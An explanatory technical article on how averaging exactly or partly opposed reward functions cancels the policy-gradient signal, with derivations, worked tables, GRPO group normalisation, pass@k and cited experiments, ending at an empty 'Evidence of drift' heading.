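# Reward cancellation in policy gradient training when opposing reward functions are averaged

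## Background: policy gradients and training with several reward functions

Reward cancellation is the loss of training signal that occurs when a reinforcement learning system averages rewards that contradict one another. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards. Developers of language models use it after the initial training on text, commonly with a policy gradient method. The reward often comes from a single scoring rule, but it can also come from several, such as two raters with different tastes, a panel of automatic judges, or separate scores for accuracy and length. Developers commonly add these scores and train on the total, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO*. If one rule gives a response plus one and another gives it minus one, the total is zero and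 the response provides no training signal. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect "reward cancellation" and propose a different training objective, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), that avoids it.

### One prompt, one response, one reward

Reward cancellation appears even in the simplest version of the problem, called a contextual bandit. Given a prompt, the policy π, usually a neural network here, assigns a probability to each possible response. The system draws one response Y from π, a reward function R assigns it a number R(Y), and the episode ends. Because there are no later steps, there is no need to work out which of many earlier choices deserves credit for the reward. Single-turn fine-tuning of a language model fits this description if a whole answer, however long, counts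 as one response. Some papers call a response an "action" or a "rollout".

With only a few possible responses, the policy can be a softmax. Each response y has an adjustable number θ_y, its logit, and

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_b exp(θ_b),

where the sum runs over all responses b. Raising one logit raises that response's probability and lowers the probability of every other. A language model has millions or billions of parameters that all its responses share, which makes the bookkeeping harder, but the small softmax shows the mechanics with one dial per response.

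Training aims to maximise the expected reward, J = E[R(Y)] = Σ_y π(y) R(y). The obvious approach is to climb the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise J fastest. But the reward may come from a unit test or a human rating, and neither has a derivative. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE that get round this. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient of J is Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the sum is itself an average over the policy's own responses:

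∇J = E[R(Y) ∇log π(Y)].

The system can estimate an average from samples. It draws some responses, scores them, and for each one moves the parameters in the direction that makes that response more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward.

This looks as if it would push up everything that earns a positive reward, good or mediocre. It would, if the pushes did not compete, but probabilities have to sum to one. For the softmax policy, the derivative of log π(Y) with respect to the logit of a response a is 1 − π(a) if a is the response drawn, and −π(a) if it is any other. Averaging over the draws gives

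∂J/∂θ_a = π(a) (R(a) − J).

So the sign depends on whether the response's reward is above the policy's current average. Suppose three responses have the probabilities and rewards below. The expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Expected gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.27 |
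| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 × (2 − 0.9) = 0.22 |

Response A earns a positive reward, but its logit rises only slightly because that reward is barely above average. A response just above average can even lose a little probability if a much better one gains a lot. The expected gradient depends on the differences between the responses' rewards, not on their overall level.

### Baselines and the advantage

The same fact allows a trick that almost every practical method uses. Subtract some number b, the baseline, from every reward before the update. The extra term this adds to the expected gradient is −b E[∇log π(Y)], and

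E[∇log π(Y)] = Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up teaching material, calls this the expected grad-log-prob lemma. The baseline may depend on the prompt, and in a batch it may depend on the other responses, but it must not depend on the response from whose reward it is subtracted.

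Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. If we add 100 to all three rewards in the table, the expected gradient stays the same, but a single draw of B, the worst response, now raises B's logit by 100 × (1 − 0.3) = 70. Draws of A and C lower it, and the average change approaches −0.27 only over a great many draws. With a baseline of 100.9, the new average reward, one draw of B changes its logit by −0.9 × 0.7 = −0.63, which is in the right direction. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use the running average of all past rewards as the baseline for the same purpose.

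A response's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. The advantage is positive when the response does better than expected and negative when it does worse, and it sets the direction and size of that response's update. A baseline changes how many samples are needed to estimate the expected gradient accurately, but if the expected gradient is zero, adding a baseline leaves it at zero. "Vanilla policy gradient" here means REINFORCE on the expected reward, with or without a baseline and with no other change to the objective.

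### Group normalisation

The ideal baseline is the policy's expected reward on the prompt in hand, which nobody knows exactly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy produces a group of G responses, a reward model scores them all, and the advantage of response i is

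A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

This is called group normalisation. Every token (word or word piece) in a response receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 mathematics questions, using groups of 64 responses. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a response's probability and penalises drift from a reference model, but the advantage is what matters for cancellation.

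If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response being scored. But subtracting this mean only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, and doesn't change its direction. With the group size of 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is 63/64.

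Dividing by the standard deviation has larger consequences. In the groups of two responses that Liu and colleagues work through, the advantages are 0.7071 and −0.7071 whenever the rewards differ, whether by one point or two. The division also gives more weight to prompts whose responses score almost alike, a bias Lambert discusses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If one response out of 64 is correct, it gets an advantage of about 7.9; if 32 are correct, each gets 1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.98 and 0.5. Some later variants of GRPO omit the division for this reason, but Lambert points out that omitting it gives less weight to hard questions on which the policy only occasionally succeeds.

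If every response in the group earns the same reward, the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. Implementations add a small positive constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, so that the division gives zero instead of an error. The group then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

### Pass@k

Average reward is a poor measure of whether a policy can still produce more than one kind of answer, so experiments on this question tend to report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took this measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, a model that writes programs, on 164 programming problems. They counted a program as successful if it passed the problem's unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the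 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

If each response succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Plugging an estimated p into this formula gives a biased answer, so Chen and colleagues generate n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. With 3 correct out of 10 and k = 2 it is 21/45, so the estimate is 0.53, against 0.51 from the plug-in formula. Both formulas presuppose independent draws from the policy for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises later users of the metric for ignoring.

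For k above 1, pass@k also depends on how varied a policy's outputs are. A policy that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest scores 50% at both k = 1 and k = 10. A policy that solves every prompt half of the time also scores 50% at k = 1, but 99.9% at k = 10. Chen and colleagues saw a related pattern when they varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. When there are several reward functions, computing pass@k separately for each shows whether a policy only ever satisfies one of them.

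Pass@k is the success rate of someone who can look at all k responses and recognise the right one. A user who asks once may therefore get a bad answer even when pass@k is high.

### Where several reward functions come from

A distribution over reward functions, written ρ, assigns a probability to each function in a set. The probabilities can represent shares of a population, degrees of belief about which function is correct, or weights a developer has chosen.

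People disagree about what makes a response good. For example, two raters might score feedback on a student's essay. Both mark down feedback that misreads the essay, but one prefers blunt criticism and the other prefers encouragement. Each rater's scores define a reward function, and if users are evenly split between the two preferences, each function has probability one half.

A prompt may not specify what even a single user wants. Someone who asks for the solution to a mathematics problem may want two lines or a detailed explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues modeled this uncertainty in an experiment with four equally likely reward functions. Each function gives 1 to a correct answer whose length falls within that function's range, and 0 to any other answer. The shortest range ends at 400 characters, and the longest runs from 4,000 to 40,000.

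Reward functions can also disagree because some judges are mistaken. In another of their experiments, each mathematics problem comes with a panel of eight judges, and each judge gives a response a reward of 1 if it matches the answer that judge considers correct. Depending on the run, only six, three or one of the eight are correct, and the training procedure is not told which. Unlike the case of the two raters, neither of whom is wrong, each problem here has a right answer, and the spread of reward functions represents ignorance of it.

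Developers also score some qualities separately on purpose. Liu and colleagues used two rewards to train a model to call external tools. One is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 if it does not, and the other runs from −3 to 3 according to how well the tool names and parameters match the reference. Neither score is in doubt, so the weights express only how much each quality should count. We can still read them as probabilities for convenience, because a sum of n rewards is n times their equally weighted average and so has a gradient in the same direction.

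In all of these cases the simplest way to get back to a single number is the averaged reward,

r̄(y) = E_{R∼ρ}[R(y)],

the mean of the rewards that response y earns across the distribution. Vanilla policy gradient on r̄ receives no other information about the reward functions, so whatever one of them adds and another takes away is gone before the first update. In the extreme case, exact opposition, two equally weighted reward functions are each other's negative, every response averages zero, and the expected gradient is zero too.

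The four cases above are less extreme. They are partial conflicts, in which the functions disagree on only some responses or by unequal amounts, so part of the signal remains after averaging. For example, with the four length preferences, a correct answer in any one of the ranges has an averaged reward of 1/4 and a wrong answer has 0, so the average still rewards correctness, but the length preferences cancel completely.

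## Why averaging opposed rewards removes the gradient

Averaging exactly opposed reward functions gives every response the same score. A policy gradient depends only on differences between scores, so the policy learns nothing. The derivation also covers rewards that only partly conflict, showing which part of the signal survives and how quickly the policy can learn from it.

Suppose that for each response Y the training system draws a reward function R from the distribution ρ, independently of Y, and scores the response with it. The objective is the expected reward over both draws. Expectations are linear, so we can average over the reward functions first:

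J = E_{Y∼π} E_{R∼ρ}[R(Y)] = E_{Y∼π}[r̄(Y)].

This is the ordinary objective with r̄ in place of R, and its gradient is ∇J = E[r̄(Y) ∇log π(Y)]. The gradient depends on ρ only through r̄, so two raters who both score a response 0 have the same effect on the expected gradient as one who scores it +10 and another who scores it −10.

The expected gradient is the same whether a developer averages all the raters' scores before each update or lets one randomly chosen rater score each response, though the random choice makes individual updates noisier. Drawing several responses and scoring them as a group doesn't prevent the cancellation either, if the group's score is the mean of its rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this gives vanilla policy gradient on r̄ for any group size.

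The argument depends on R and Y being independent. If the policy knew which rater would score its answer, it could answer each rater differently, and r̄ would no longer summarise the problem.

### The condition for a zero gradient

For a softmax policy with one logit per response, the gradient has the same form as with a single reward function:

∂J/∂θ_a = π(a) (r̄(a) − J).

This is zero for every response only if each response with positive probability has an averaged reward r̄ equal to J. A softmax with finite logits gives every response positive probability, so r̄ must be the same for all of them. Conversely, if r̄ equals a constant c everywhere, then J is also c and every term is zero.

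The gradient also vanishes when the average reward is a nonzero constant. Suppose one rater gives 1 to blunt feedback and 0 to encouraging feedback, and the other does the reverse. Both kinds of feedback average 1/2, so the gradient is zero even though neither rater gives a negative score. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the opposing signals as cancelling out, "resulting in no reward". That is accurate for their experiment, where the rewards are +1 and −1, but in general the gradient vanishes because every response gets the same average reward.

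A related inequality covers cases that are close to flat. Because π(a) is at most 1,

‖∇J‖² = Σ_a π(a)² (r̄(a) − J)² ≤ Σ_a π(a) (r̄(a) − J)²,

and the right-hand side is the variance of the averaged reward over the policy's own responses. So the gradient can never be longer than the standard deviation of r̄. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound of this kind for language models, whose responses all share the same parameters. For each prompt, the length of the gradient is at most

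6 L γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's logits react to changes in its parameters. The mean reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt on which the policy does badly can have as small a gradient as one on which it does well. The standard deviation here is across responses, not across raters. Under exact opposition the raters can be as far apart as the scale allows while the standard deviation of r̄ is zero.

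If r̄ is constant, the gradient is zero for any differentiable policy, because we can subtract J as a baseline and write the gradient as E[(r̄(Y) − J) ∇log π(Y)]. But when responses share parameters, a zero gradient no longer implies a constant r̄. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policies that compute each logit from a list of features of the response. The update to a response's logit then depends on its own advantage and on the advantages of other responses with similar or opposite features, and these contributions can cancel.

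For example, suppose a policy with a single parameter θ gives three responses the logits −θ, 0 and θ, and their averaged rewards are 1, 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the gradient is zero because the two rewarded responses contribute equal and opposite terms. The gradient is zero only at that point, though, and a small change to θ in either direction raises the expected reward. When r̄ is constant, the expected reward is the same for every θ.

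### A majority of any size takes everything

A two-response example shows how the signal fades as the two sides come closer to balance. A share α of the reward functions gives +1 to response a and −1 to response b, and the remaining 1 − α do the reverse. The averaged rewards are

r̄(a) = α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1 and r̄(b) = −(2α − 1).

Let p be the probability of a, and let the policy's only parameter be the logit gap d = θ_a − θ_b, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Then J = (2α − 1)(2p − 1). Since the derivative of p with respect to d is p(1 − p),

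dJ/dd = 2(2α − 1) p(1 − p).

The table gives this gradient for a policy that starts at p = 0.5. The last column gives the approximate number of updates before p reaches 0.99, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Share α favouring a | r̄(a) | Gradient at p = 0.5 | Updates to reach p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 540 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,080 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 27,000 |
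| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | never |

When 51% of the reward functions favour a, training takes fifty times as long as when all of them do, but it converges to the same policy. For any α above 0.5, J rises with p all the way to p = 1, so the best policy always produces a rather than mixing a and b in proportion to their support. At α = 0.51, that policy earns an averaged reward of 0.02, and 49% of the reward functions give it −1 every time.

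At α = 0.5 the expected reward is zero for every p, because one side's expected reward is 2p − 1 and the other's is 1 − 2p. A policy that always produces a, one that always produces b, and one that chooses between them with equal probability all have the same expected reward.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Rate or Fate?*, which studies GRPO training with rewards from an unreliable checker. The checker passes correct answers at the true positive rate and incorrect answers at the false positive rate. If it is right with probability α on both kinds of answer, the difference between the rates is α − (1 − α), which is again 2α − 1. In their analysis, the sign of this difference determines whether the policy moves towards correct or incorrect answers, and its size affects only the speed. When the difference is zero, the policy does not move systematically towards either.

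To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python code, and added artificial noise to the rewards. Validation accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. Their checker makes random mistakes about a fact, whereas opposed raters each apply a consistent preference. But in both cases, the expected gradient depends on the average rewards.

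Group normalisation can remove the slowdown at 51%, depending on what the developer normalises. If the system first computes r̄ exactly, a group's rewards are all either 0.02 or −0.02. Dividing by their standard deviation makes the advantages as large as they would be with rewards of 1 and −1, so the policy learns as quickly from a bare majority as from a unanimous one. In Rad and colleagues' setting, each response receives a single noisy reward of 0 or 1. When half the answers are correct, the standard deviation of these rewards is 0.5 however unreliable the checker is, so dividing by it doesn't restore the weak signal. At exactly α = 0.5, normalisation doesn't help because the normalised advantage of a flat r̄ is zero.

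With more than two responses, a small difference in averaged reward can cause longer delays. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that with exact gradients, a softmax policy eventually reaches the best response, and its shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. But the constant in that rate depends on the starting point.

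In one example from Shang and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the response worth 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. They prove that a mediocre response can delay training in this way for arbitrarily long. A partial conflict can create this situation by leaving the majority's favourite response with only a slightly higher reward than a response that nobody minds.

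### What survives the averaging

Most reward functions that conflict also agree about something. To separate the two parts, write each reward function as

R(y) = r̄(y) + D_R(y),

where D_R(y) is the amount by which R departs from the average on response y. By construction these deviations average to zero for every response. Training on R alone would follow the gradient of r̄ plus the gradient of D_R. Averaged over ρ, the D_R gradients cancel and only the gradient of r̄ remains.

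In the earlier example, both raters of essay feedback give 1 point for feedback that reads the essay accurately and 0 for feedback that misreads it. One adds half a point for bluntness and takes off half a point for encouragement, and the other does the opposite. The last two columns give the expected gradient for a policy that starts with all four kinds of feedback equally likely.

| Feedback | Blunt-preferring rater | Encouragement-preferring rater | r̄ | Gradient, blunt-preferring rater alone | Gradient, averaged reward |
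|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, blunt | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Accurate, encouraging | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Inaccurate, blunt | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Inaccurate, encouraging | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

With the averaged reward, the policy learns accuracy but isn't pushed towards either style. If it were trained only on the rater who prefers bluntness, it would learn both accuracy and bluntness. The strength of the style preferences doesn't affect r̄ as long as the two sides are balanced. If the raters added and subtracted 50 points instead of half a point, the last column would be the same.

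Conflicting rewards therefore often go unnoticed, because the policy's accuracy improves and the training curve looks healthy. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with four length preferences, for example, training on the averaged reward gave the same overall success rate on mathematics problems as ROSA did, but most of the answers were between 400 and 1,600 characters long. The averaged reward did not favour that range. Presumably the answers clustered there because the model already tended to produce answers of that length, or because of how training moves a policy among answers with equal rewards.

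### Cancellation and ties

When several responses share the highest averaged reward, the objective has a tie. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, A, B and C, and two equally likely reward functions. One gives 1 to A and 0 to the others, and the other gives 1 to B and 0 to the others. The averaged rewards are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the expected reward is

J = (1 − π(C))/2.

A policy that starts with equal probabilities has J = 1/3. The gradient is about 0.056 on the logits of A and B and −0.111 on the logit of C, so the policy still learns to avoid C. But the expected reward depends only on π(C), so when π(C) = 0, every split between A and B, including all A or all B, has the same value of 1/2. If the reward functions had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the best policy would always choose A.

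Training favors whichever of A and B starts out more likely, even though their averaged rewards are equal. This happens because the gradient on each logit is proportional to the response's probability. Suppose A, B and C start at probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If we follow the exact gradient in small steps, then by the time C has fallen to 0.01, A has risen to about 0.90 and B has dropped to about 0.09. The ratio of A's probability to B's has grown from 2.5 to about 10.

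If the process continues indefinitely, B's share goes to zero. Rad and colleagues find the same for GRPO, where the good response that starts with the highest probability ends up with all the probability. A and B stay even only if they start exactly even, and sampling noise would soon upset that balance. This is consistent with Mei and colleagues' convergence proof because, when responses tie for best, the proof covers their combined probability but not how it is divided among them.

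Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, to the objective would settle the tie between A and B by making them equally likely. Mei and colleagues show that the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̄/τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus. The drawback is that C, which neither reward function favours, always gets some probability too. With τ = 0.1, A and B each get about 0.498 and C gets 0.003. With τ = 0.5, C gets about 0.16.

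A tie in the average reward r̄ can come from indifference as well as disagreement. A single rater who gives 1/2 to both A and B and 0 to C produces the same r̄ as two raters, one who gives 1 to A and 0 to the rest, and one who gives 1 to B and 0 to the rest. Vanilla policy gradient therefore trains the policy identically in both cases.

When reward functions are exactly opposed, every response gets the same average reward, so the policy has no lower-scoring response to learn to avoid. Unlike in an ordinary tie, the averages are equal because one function's high score for a response offsets another's low score for the same response, and neither score can be recovered from the average.

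### Tasks with several steps, and several prompts

In a task with several steps, such as controlling a robot, the policy maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return is also linear in the rewards, so r̄ again replaces the individual reward functions. Mei and colleagues give the softmax gradient for this setting. For action a in state s it is

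d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of taking a there, counting all later rewards. The gradient vanishes when the advantage is zero for every action in every state that the policy visits.

So whether the gradient disappears depends on whether whole returns cancel, not on the rewards at any single step. When two reward functions are exactly opposed on the first step but agree on the second, the first action still receives a gradient if it affects the second step. Averaged rewards can also differ at every step and still produce no gradient. Suppose going left has an averaged reward of 1 now and −1 at the next step, while going right has 0 at both. Both totals are 0, so without discounting there is no gradient on the choice. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which creates a weak preference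 for it.

Objectives in multi-step tasks usually conflict partially. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often contributions from different objectives cancel when a system merges all rewards into one number before a PPO update. The objectives often agreed early in training, since an agent that has to move forward must first learn to stay upright. Cancellation persisted throughout training, and conflicts became more common as the agent improved. In the Building-9d environment, the share of training steps in which a pair of objectives had opposing gradients often levelled off at 30% to 55%.

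These figures do not measure how much learning was lost. Two gradients can point in broadly opposite directions and still have a substantial sum. Also, at the best policy for any weighted sum of objectives, the weighted gradients must sum to zero, because otherwise the policy could still improve. Cancellation there means that training has finished, whereas under exact opposition the gradients cancel at every policy, including the untrained one.

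With several prompts, the condition applies to each prompt separately. If every prompt x has its own logits, the gradient for response a to prompt x is

μ(x) π(a|x) (r̄(x, a) − J(x)),

where μ(x) is how often the prompt occurs and J(x) is the policy's expected reward on it. Differences in reward between prompts do not help. If every response to an easy question averages 1 and every response to a hard one averages 0, the policy has nothing to learn from either.

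Rewards can balance across prompts without removing the gradient. Suppose half of the students ask for blunt feedback and half for encouragement, and raters reward the style requested. Both styles average zero reward over all prompts, but within each prompt one scores higher, so a policy that can tell the requests apart learns to follow them. The signals would cancel only for a policy that ignored the prompt. In the parity task that GX-Chen and colleagues use to demonstrate reward cancellation, the two reward functions are opposed within every prompt, so they cancel even for a policy that uses the prompt.

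### Is vanilla policy gradient "fundamentally incapable"?

GX-Chen and colleagues write that when reward functions contradict one another, vanilla policy gradient is "fundamentally incapable of optimization". This is true when the rewards are exactly opposed, but the cause is the objective more than the method. J has the same value for every policy, so every policy is already optimal, and any other way of maximising J would fail too. Random search over network weights, for example, would give every network the same score.

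That rules out the usual remedies for slow training. Taking more samples, or choosing a baseline to minimise the variance, as Weaver (2013) proposes in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, only brings the estimate closer to the true gradient, which is zero. PPO multiplies its updates by the advantage, and every advantage is zero when r̄ is flat and the baseline is exact. Raising the learning rate has no effect on a step of zero.

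Razin and colleagues trained two language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had responses with similarly low scores, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. The optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt whose responses all score about the same still contributes negligibly compared with the others. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus were not enough to solve the problem either.

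A round of supervised training on example answers beforehand did help. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them. Supervised training worked because better responses existed but the untrained policy almost never produced them. When the rewards are exactly opposed, no response has a higher averaged reward than any other. Example answers could still move the policy towards one side's preferences, but later training on r̄ would neither reinforce nor undo the change.

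Adding a term to the objective can move the policy, but not necessarily towards anything the raters want. When r̄ is the same for every response, an entropy bonus pushes the policy towards giving all possible responses equal probability, which for a language model means random strings of tokens. A penalty for drifting from a reference model, as in GRPO, keeps the policy at the reference. A set score, such as the highest reward among several responses, can do better because it is computed separately for each reward function before averaging.

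The claim is too strong for conflicting preferences in general. In the example with a 51% majority, the two sides contradict each other on every response, yet vanilla policy gradient still has an optimum and an expected gradient that leads to it. Policy gradient also succeeded in another of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, which uses six reward functions with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each function gives its highest reward along a different curve, and the curves come together in some regions and separate in others. With a small entropy bonus, policy gradient converged on the reward functions with the largest weights, successfully optimising the average but neglecting the minority.

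## What training does when the rewards cancel

GX-Chen and colleagues tested exactly opposite rewards on a toy task about odd and even numbers. The policy reads three different integers and writes five more, choosing from a vocabulary of 20. The first reward function, R₁, gives +1 if all five have the same parity as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if the answer mixes odd and even numbers. The second, R₂, is the negative of R₁. After the prompt 4, 12, 7, for example, R₁ gives +1 to the answer 3, 9, 1, 15, 5 and −1 to 2, 8, 16, 4, 6. Both functions give 0 to 3, 8, 1, 15, 5.

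The policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with only three blocks and random initial weights. Training ran for 2,048 steps. Each step used 256 prompts from a training set of 512, with 16 responses per prompt, for a total of about 8.4 million scored responses per run. GX-Chen and colleagues then drew 512 responses to each of 512 new prompts to compute pass@k.

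Vanilla policy gradient ended with the same pass@k curve as the untrained model. So did a version that multiplied each response's reward by a diversity bonus, which is larger for responses that differ from the rest of their group. Only the two versions of ROSA, which use a set score, learned anything. The set score combines the rewards of the 16 responses under each reward function separately before averaging. The ROSA curves start at about 50% at k = 1, and as k grows the samples include both types of answer.

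### Why the trained model matches the untrained one

In this experiment, both reward functions score every response. A response that scores r under R₁ scores −r under R₂, so when the two are averaged equally, the reward is zero before it multiplies any gradient. The update for each batch is therefore exactly zero, not just zero on average. The optimiser, Adam, doesn't move the network's weights if every gradient it has received is zero. Weight decay would have changed the network, because it shrinks the weights at every step regardless of the gradient, but the experiment did not use it. After 8.4 million responses, the network still has its initial weights.

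The diversity bonus fails for the same reason, because multiplying an average reward of zero by any bonus still gives zero. Multiplying each reward function by the bonus before averaging wouldn't help, since the bonus is the same for both functions and their rewards would still cancel.

Adding the bonus instead of multiplying by it would leave some signal, but that signal would have little to do with parity. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible answers, so if the bonus counts how many other responses in the group are different, a policy that guesses at random already earns almost the maximum.

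We can estimate the untrained model's curve by assuming that it picks each integer with equal probability. Half of the 20 integers are odd, so all five picks have the same parity as the prompt's last integer with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, and all five have the opposite parity with the same probability. The table shows the chance that at least one of k responses satisfies a given reward function, both for this model and for a policy that has learned both types of answer and produces each half the time.

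| Samples k | Uniform guessing, 1 − (31/32)^k | Even split, 1 − 0.5^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 75% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 39.8% | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 98.3% | almost 100% |

With enough samples, even random guessing produces both types of answer, so the informative part of the curve is at small k. At k = 1, no policy can average more than 50% across the two reward functions, because no answer satisfies both.

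The even split is better than uniform guessing only by some measures. Both have an expected reward of zero under each function. Someone who sees a single response gets −1 half the time from the even split, but about 3% of the time from uniform guessing, which usually gives 0. The even split helps someone who can look at several responses and choose among them.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe ROSA as the only method that makes any progress on this task, which is true of the methods they compared. They did not test a policy whose input identifies the reward function that applies, or other methods for combining conflicting rewards. They also built the reward functions to be exact opposites, and used a tiny model with no earlier training that would make some answers more likely than others. The experiment confirms the derivation, but it doesn't show how often real reward functions are close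 enough to exact opposites for cancellation to matter.

### Scoring each response with one reward function

Having every rater score every response is expensive, so a developer might have one randomly chosen rater score each response. If the raters' rewards are exactly opposed, the mean update is still zero, but the individual updates are not, so the policy drifts randomly.

Take two responses, a and b, with one reward function giving +1 to a and −1 to b and the other doing the reverse. Let p be the probability of a, d the logit gap between a and b, and η the learning rate. If the policy draws a, the gap changes by η(1 − p), up or down with equal probability, depending on which function scores it. If the policy draws b, the gap changes by ηp, again up or down with equal probability. The mean change is zero and the variance is

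p η²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) η²p² = η² p(1 − p).

So the logit gap follows a random walk with no preferred direction. Its steps are largest when the two responses are equally likely and shrink as either one becomes more likely, so a policy that reaches an extreme stays there for a long time. The table shows this for η = 0.1 and one response per update. The last column is the number of updates needed to change the gap by about one unit if the steps stayed the same size.

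| Probability of a | Typical step in the logit gap | Updates for a change of about 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 100,000 |

If we treat the walk as continuous, the expected number of updates before the gap first reaches L or −L, starting from zero, is

(2/η²)(L² + 2 cosh L − 2).

With η = 0.1, a policy that starts at p = 0.5 takes about 2,400 updates on average to give one of the responses a probability of 0.9, and about 24,000 to reach 0.99. With exact gradients, a 51% majority takes about 27,000 updates to reach 0.99, so noise alone can produce an equally one-sided policy in a similar time. If p starts at 0.5, the policy is equally likely to end up favoring either response. If p starts at 0.7, it reaches 0.99 before 0.01 in about 59% of runs.

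In theory the policy always comes back from an extreme eventually, but its stays there get so long that the share of time it spends near an even split shrinks towards zero.

Noise can also lead the policy to favour the minority's response when the majority is narrow. At p = 0.5 and with 51% of the reward functions favouring a, the average step towards a is 0.001, one fiftieth of the typical random step. The average steps add up in proportion to the number of updates, while the random steps add up only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the policy usually ends up favouring a. In about one run in forty, however, it reaches a probability of 0.99 for the minority's response before it does so for a.

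*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that, for REINFORCE, averaging K independent estimates per update leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by K. Averaging over several responses reduces the noise in this way only if each response gets its own randomly chosen rater. If one rater scores the whole batch, the update pushes the policy towards that rater's preference, and at p = 0.5 and η = 0.1 the logit gap moves by about 0.05 per update regardless of batch size.

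The optimiser also affects whether the policy gets stuck at the extremes. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. For a single logit gap, this cancels most of the shrinking shown in the table, so the policy keeps moving.

Another variant, the natural policy gradient, accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) models it as a mixture of steady movement and random diffusion, where the diffusion grows with the variance of the rewards. If two responses have equal mean rewards and a reward variance of 1, the model's equations reduce to an average push on p of

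η²(1 − 2p)/2,

which points back towards an even split. REINFORCE produces a similar push, but multiplied by p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.99 that makes it about 10,000 times weaker, which is another way of seeing why REINFORCE stays near an extreme for so long.

### Evidence of drift

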